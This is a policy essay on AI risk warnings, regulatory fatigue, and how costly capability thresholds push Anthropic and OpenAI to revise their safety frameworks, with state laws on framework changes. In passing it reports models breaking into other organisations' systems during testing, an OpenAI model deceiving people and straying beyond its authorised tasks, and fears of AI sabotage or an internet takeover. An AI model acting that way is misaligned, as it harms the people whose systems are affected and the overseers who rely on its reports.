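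The lack of known outcomes also makes it harder for companies to copy the most successful remedy, which is to state a probability. Weather forecasters can compare their stated chance of frost with what happened on thousands of nights. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within about ten years at 10%. Jones complains that such round numbers come without evidence. A company could more usefully give probabilities for things that people can check soon, such as whether its next model will break into a particular test network. People could then use its record on those forecasts to judge its more alarming ones.

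The weather studies are also about people protecting themselves, which usually takes little effort. Sheltering from a tornado takes a short time, whereas a government that acts on an AI warning may delay an industry and annoy its voters. When acting is more disruptive, people have more reason to wait for confirmation. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a faulty dam siren has gone off so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. Officials who hear an AI warning can also wait, and the time they lose may be the main harm from earlier false alarms.

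### Tired regulators

Regulatory fatigue occurs when officials become less willing to act, or give reports less attention, after earlier triggers led to nothing. Attention can fall even if every official still believes the warnings. If an agency can investigate only 50 of the 500 reports it receives in a year, and can't tell in advance which ones matter, it will overlook nine out of ten serious cases.

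Inaction alone is poor evidence of fatigue. An agency, like the Georgia residents who had no shelter, may believe a warning but be unable to act on it, in its case because it lacks the legal power or staff.

When Anthropic explained why it revised its policy in 2026, it wrote that governments had acted slowly, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had gained little ground at the federal level. This explanation suited the company, which was giving up an implied promise to stop unilaterally. But it doesn't describe fatigue, since officials who care mostly about growth may never have believed the earlier warnings, rather than grown tired of them.

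Jack Clark of Anthropic looked back on the GPT-2 episode five years later with a different worry. He had come to distrust policies, such as licences for AI developers or a worldwide pause, that depend on a very confident view of one future danger. He thought supporters of these policies failed to see how unpopular the ideas were, and were creating and equipping their own opponents by pushing them. He still wanted governments to monitor AI systems and measure their abilities, which he thought would be useful whatever happened.

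Clark also warned that "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time." He argued that governments rarely give up powers, so the powers they take today are the minimum they will have in future. As an example, he cited the American nuclear regulator, which seems to have discouraged the building of reactors.

Clark's ratchet is nearly the opposite of fatigue. If he is right, a false alarm may leave behind a rule that stays in force after the reason for it is gone, making the government too active, whereas fatigue would make it too passive the next time. Both could happen in turn, if resentment of an unnecessary rule stops a necessary one. Clark works for a company that such rules would bind, but he was just as wary of rules that would burden its smaller rivals and open-source developers.

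### Laws in three states

State legislators don't seem to have tired of regulating AI risks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets rules about safety frameworks and gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law signed in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

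All three laws came after years of warnings, including the false one about GPT-2, and the later laws have stricter reporting and audit requirements than the first. If false alarms had worn legislators out, the later laws should have been weaker or never passed. This evidence is only moderately strong, because a legislator can vote for more disclosure without believing that any particular model is dangerous, and the laws might have come sooner without the false alarms.

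If federal officials have decided that their temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unnecessary, they may hesitate before ordering another. That would be much better evidence of alarm fatigue than anything that followed GPT-2.

### The debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. People still took an interest in his warning, although ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces such fears back to at least 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control.

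Recent events probably helped. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but the public now had actual break-ins to consider along with the forecasts.

Amodei's warning is unusual because it has a date. By September 2027, people will know whether agents have taken over the internet. If they haven't, people may still disagree about whether he was right, because he said safeguards could prevent a takeover.

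Jones has lost patience with AI companies, which he accuses of crying wolf for years. He suspects that each new warning of catastrophe is meant to help them sell shares or burden rivals with regulation. He still thinks that AI could help people build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. He wants stronger rules and more openness from the companies, and his distrust of them makes him keener on regulation.

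A false alarm can make people both less willing to do what a company asks and more willing to have the government control the company. Jones cites 89% public support for regulation, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but that figure doesn't measure how many people believe a company when it calls a model dangerous. To measure a cry-wolf effect, pollsters would have to ask the same people about their trust before an alarm, after it, and again once it looked false. No published poll appears to have done this for AI.

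### Competition and lobbying

Competition explains the slow federal response better than fatigue does. Anthropic cites competition in its account, and it fits the contrast between the federal government and the states, because state legislatures have less reason to worry about falling behind China. Fatigue should have affected both, since state and federal politicians heard the same warnings.

Lobbying better explains why the state laws were weakened. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 after strong opposition from technology companies. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. New York's legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation,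 which the governor negotiated down to $1 million. Politicians who had stopped believing the warnings would more likely have dropped the bills than rewritten them.

The explanations partly overlap. A lobbyist can use an old false alarm to argue against a new rule, and a politician who fears losing a race with China will welcome a reason to doubt the danger. In both cases the false alarm is mostly an excuse, so a developer deciding whether to warn the public should allow for some lost credibility but shouldn't expect silence to keep governments ready to act.

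## Whether costly thresholds lead companies to rewrite their frameworks

A company that writes its own capability thresholds can also change them, and it has the strongest reason to do so when reaching one would be expensive. Assuming that benchmark skill transfers fully to the real world makes a company reach its thresholds earlier, often on weak evidence. If the company responds by weakening the thresholds, this cautious assumption will have led it to remove the protection before the real danger arrives.

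### How the cost does its work

Suppose a framework requires a company to stop training new models until it has safeguards that nobody knows how to build. The staff testing the latest model know this, so if the results are ambiguous enough to defend either finding, they will feel pressure to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. They can reach that conclusion without lying if they order another test after an alarming result and accept a reassuring one straight away.

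As models improve, that finding eventually becomes impossible to defend. The company must then either do everything its rule requires or change the rule.

The decision rule for a single alarm gives an idea of how strong the pressure is. Let $s$ be the share of the loss from a disaster that would fall on the company itself. A company that considered only its own interests would declare a threshold reached when

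$$p > \frac{C}{e\,s\,L}$$

Suppose again that $L$ is 1,000 and $e$ is 0.5, and that the company would bear a tenth of the loss. If the declaration costs 1, as extra monitoring might, the cutoff is 2%. If it triggers a halt that costs 100, the cutoff is 200%, so no evidence would lead the company to make the declaration. Many people at real AI companies care about the other nine tenths of the loss, but they have to argue against the company's interests.

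Once the finding is unavoidable, the company's choice depends on $R$, what it would lose by changing the rule. Most of that loss would be trust, and it would be smaller if few people noticed the change. The company loses less by rewriting the rule than by keeping it whenever $C$, the loss from keeping it, is greater than $R$.

The assumption of full transfer raises $C$ because it triggers alarms early, typically by 10 to 22 months at METR's doubling time for thresholds about replacing experienced researchers. If the rule requires more monitoring, the company pays for those extra months of it. If the rule requires a halt, the company goes without a new model for that long while its rivals release several.

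### Pressure on the people who assess risk

The best evidence for the first step comes from Karnofsky, who worked on the framework at Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next two thresholds within two years, one for more advanced weapons and one for dramatically faster AI research. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

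He writes that this subjected risk assessment to "distortive pressures". Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have done the company great damage with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. But he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

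Companies rarely admit to such pressure, so Karnofsky's testimony is valuable. But it also supports the revision he led, which gave him a reason to emphasize the pressure. His denial that the pressure affected the results is harder to rely on, because someone who has felt it for a year is badly placed to judge. GovAI describes the same incentive but doesn't claim that it changed any particular finding.

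Anthropic behaved differently when the cost was lower. It turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 although the evidence was ambiguous, and it says it could do so alone at reasonable cost. Karnofsky concludes that a rule works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a race, in which a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for a world record.

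### Changes before 2026

Anthropic first rewrote its policy in October 2024. The original version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The new version made it a checkpoint that prompts further tests but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained that abilities at the original level did not need those safeguards, so in effect it expected the threshold to produce a false alarm.

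The same rewrite made another part of the policy stricter by requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. This rule led to the ASL-3 precaution seven months later.

Anthropic also made a less visible change to the policy's escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to act.

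This made the promise to pause much weaker, since a competitor in that position is far more likely than an imminent catastrophe. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings but omits the escape clause. Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one best fits the description "quiet", although anyone could have found the new wording in the policy.

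In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that thresholds don't naturally come in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog lists both the dropped commitment and the new one, but the summary on Anthropic's updates page mentions only the new one and calls the revision minor.

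### Insiders and the ASL-3 deadline

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders. It also excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to get around the company's controls, even if no government was involved.

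Anthropic reasoned that the danger ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. For its threshold on automated research, it was mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

This argument is reasonable about likelihood, but it underweights the consequences of a theft. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but if a single employee posted the weights online, everyone would have permanent access to a model without safeguards.

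Karnofsky's account suggests that the deadline mattered. He says people at Anthropic disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees who were allowed to handle the weights. He thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the standard did not require this, he thinks the company would probably have met it even without limiting how much data could leave its systems, which was one of its main security projects.

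Anthropic therefore reduced a requirement, shortly before it took effect, to something the company could meet. This is a small example of the second step. The first step didn't happen, because Anthropic added the safeguards instead of arguing that Opus 4 didn't need them.

Anthropic published the new version with the changes marked and explained them in the changelog. But on its updates page, it called the update "a minor revision, amending a footnote", which understates its significance because it changed who the security had to stop. People outside the company had little time to object before Anthropic announced that it had met the standard.

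### Version 3.0

The largest revision came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language, moved the most demanding safeguards into Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and kept the existing ASL-3 protections as Anthropic's own commitment.

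The company also agreed to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it decides to go ahead with a model partly because competitors pose similar risks, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects most of the board.

Anthropic announced the main change in a long post, and Karnofsky explained it at even greater length. The smaller changes were harder to spot. GovAI noticed that the new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, and found no explanation for either. Anthropic had never set a formal threshold for cyber operations, but it had listed them as an ability it was actively assessing. Six weeks after the policy changed, the company held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills.

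The changelog lists the changes in most other versions, but for version 3.0 it only links to the announcement. Anthropic's updates page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which would be the hardest for readers to compare by hand.

The revision also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. A model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The revision came two weeks later and left only a higher threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress.

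Cost doesn't explain that sequence very well, though it looks a lot like the two-step mechanism. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own, and it had just voluntarily published a report on that kind of risk for Opus 4.6. Karnofsky had also been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, well before Opus 4.6 existed. The higher thresholds are a more convincing motive because they could have led to a long pause.

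### Whether uncertain alarms caused the rewrite

Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy: the earlier thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. Of these, only the ambiguity is a problem caused by uncertain alarms.

With a perfect test for when each model became dangerous, Anthropic would never have raised a false alarm, but the highest level of security would have been just as hard to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which says that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Competitors would also still have been free to continue while Anthropic paused.

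The current policy gives even less weight to ambiguity. Its introduction attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace. Anthropic says this "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the commitment in anticipation. Karnofsky preferred this to waiting until the last moment, because he thought waiting would send other companies a much stronger signal that they could abandon commitments when they became inconvenient.

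The three causes affect one another. With a perfect test, Anthropic could have shown governments convincing evidence, which might have made them more willing to regulate. But Anthropic's own explanation suggests that better tests alone would not have kept the commitment in place, so people who oppose worst-case assumptions can't fairly blame the whole rewrite on false alarms.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

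Many people saw the revision as a broken promise, although the escape clause had formally allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to competitors since October 2024. Anthropic had continued to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would have expected a footnote to make that commitment conditional. GovAI says the company gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this.

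GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option was to drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. They think this was the best option because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company won't follow.

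They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that calls the risk too high and justifies the release anyway won't cause the public reaction that a pause would. But they had already doubted that the company would pause. They also worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding new reports.

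The comparison leaves out a fourth option: keeping a commitment to pause but making the pause short enough to be believable. Promising to stop for six weeks and publish the evidence would have set a company back far less than an open-ended halt. Karnofsky would probably object that even a short pause might come at the wrong time, but the promise would have given outsiders something definite to check.

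### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Defines the research threshold as double the pace of AI progress, not double the productivity of researchers; says the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Readers had found the wording unclear |
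| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 26 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To match the danger more closely |
| 3.4, July 8 | Says the research threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown; lets the company show fully unredacted reports to 200 employees instead of nearly all staff; requires it to disclose redactions | The threshold is hard to define; some information is very sensitive |

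The April definition is much more demanding than it may sound. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so that effective scale grows ninefold. Double the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' normal progress in a year. In general, if algorithms account for a share $a$ of normal progress (measured in doublings) and AI speeds up only that part, it has to speed it up by a factor of

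$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

$m$ is 3 when algorithms account for half of progress, as in the example, and 4 when they account for a third. AI that doubled researchers' productivity would fall well short of either value.

Anthropic says it had always meant this, and the wording of its older threshold supports that. But its two descriptions of the April revision don't quite match. The updates page says neither change significantly affected the policy's substance, while the changelog says the new definition "involves some substantive changes".

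Under the July revision, AI doesn't reach the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in research. If researchers were running out of easy ideas and their progress would halve without AI, AI could double the rate of progress just by keeping it at its old pace. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but it also ruled out one way of reaching the threshold about a month before Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by somewhat less than a factor of 2.

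The May revision came two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged it below the redefined threshold. A model now meets the threshold only if a well-funded team could use it for the whole process of designing and deploying a new weapon that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists. The timing isn't strong evidence of pressure, though, because Anthropic still blocked much of biology on the public version.

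None of these revisions was secret, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes since the previous report. Outsiders can't tell from a single revision whether a company is correcting a bad definition or avoiding an inconvenient finding, so the overall pattern is more informative. Since 2024, Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules for reporting and outside review, but several other changes have made its thresholds harder to reach or its safeguard requirements easier to meet.

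### The threshold Anthropic declared anyway

If the consequences of a finding influence whether a company makes it, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare a threshold reached once doing so no longer implied a pause. It declared one reached in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company amended its prospectus, the document that describes it to potential shareholders. An earlier version had warned that Anthropic might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. The November 10 version said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

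This fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest risk reports would be easier without severe self-imposed consequences, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's models had improved enormously since February, so it may have become impossible to deny that they had crossed the threshold. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave the company a strong reason to be frank regardless of its safety policy.

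The declaration also may not have made an outside review compulsory. Anthropic must get one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. But the company's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, says that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On a literal reading, the company could reach the threshold through its expected progress without any existing model triggering the review.

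### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception into its framework before it needed one. The second version, from April 2025, says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous model is freely available elsewhere.

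With such a clause, a company can relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework. The public announcement makes this harder to do quietly, and the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far they can fall. But if several companies had similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

OpenAI included the clause openly. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that its list of changes didn't mention that it had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. Anthropic had made a similar omission in October 2024.

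In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement came eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This looks at first like a repeat of the second step, with a company rewriting its rules just as a model may have reached the most demanding threshold.

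But OpenAI then declared on September 1 that Astra met the existing threshold, when it could have waited for the new framework and applied a more convenient definition. It had also made its new monitoring compulsory for a large class of training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring had not covered the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That miss gave OpenAI a good reason to make its rules stricter.

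Who applies the rules also matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### When companies accepted the cost

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that companies don't always avoid an expensive finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do. OpenAI also paused its largest training run.

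The finding did not prevent a release, however. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as the first model at the Critical level that OpenAI planned to release. Reaching the threshold therefore meant delay, extra monitoring and tighter security. These are real burdens, but far smaller than the open-ended pause that Anthropic's old policy implied.

Reuters reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

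This shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, but it is only indirect evidence about capability thresholds, because the problem was the model's behavior rather than its abilities. Customers have little use for a model that deceives them, so the company's commercial interests and safety rules were partly aligned. They often conflict over dangerous abilities, because the skill that helps a model attack software also helps it fix software.

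Anthropic's decisions of November 30 are a better test. Besides delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic made these decisions nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and no fixed commitment required them.

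Karnofsky argued that a company without such a promise could still stop when it made sense to, and Anthropic's delay supports him. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions of the delay itself and can change both. Customers and governments can't plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgment at the time.

As far as anyone can yet tell, all of these burdens lasted weeks or a few months. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a voluntary framework, and none of these cases contradicts him. They suggest that companies can keep a threshold if the response it requires is manageable. A company that assumes full transfer would therefore do better to tie its early alarms to modest safeguards than to a halt it won't carry out.

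### What the law requires when a framework changes

Until 2026, only the companies' own rules limited how they could revise their frameworks. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and requires the company to keep a public record of them. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give outsiders advance warning.

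Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian rule.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must record in a changelog how and why they updated their framework. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

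These rules would have made some past revisions harder to overlook. If SB 53 had applied in October 2024, Anthropic would have had to publicly justify its broader escape clause, provided the clause counted as a material change. The law probably wouldn't have affected the May 2025 change on insiders, because Anthropic published that change immediately and gave its reasons. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material, and Anthropic considered that one minor.

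A larger gap is that the legal duties may not cover companies' better-known voluntary policies. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has a similar document. If only those documents count as frameworks under the law, a company can change its voluntary policy without giving the state a justification. It could still face trouble if the two documents contradicted each other, but it could avoid that by promising less in the legal one.

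None of the three regimes forbids a company from raising its thresholds or dropping a costly safeguard, although the European code expects frameworks to keep up with the state of the art. In California, a developer can weaken its framework if it explains the change within a month. This requirement raises $R$, the burden of rewriting, but $C$ would still be much larger for a company facing a pause of several years.

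Publication rules also do little to reduce the pressure on evaluators. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An evaluator who chooses the more convenient of two defensible findings would usually be exempt. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help more, if the auditors see the raw test results and don't depend on the company for most of their income.
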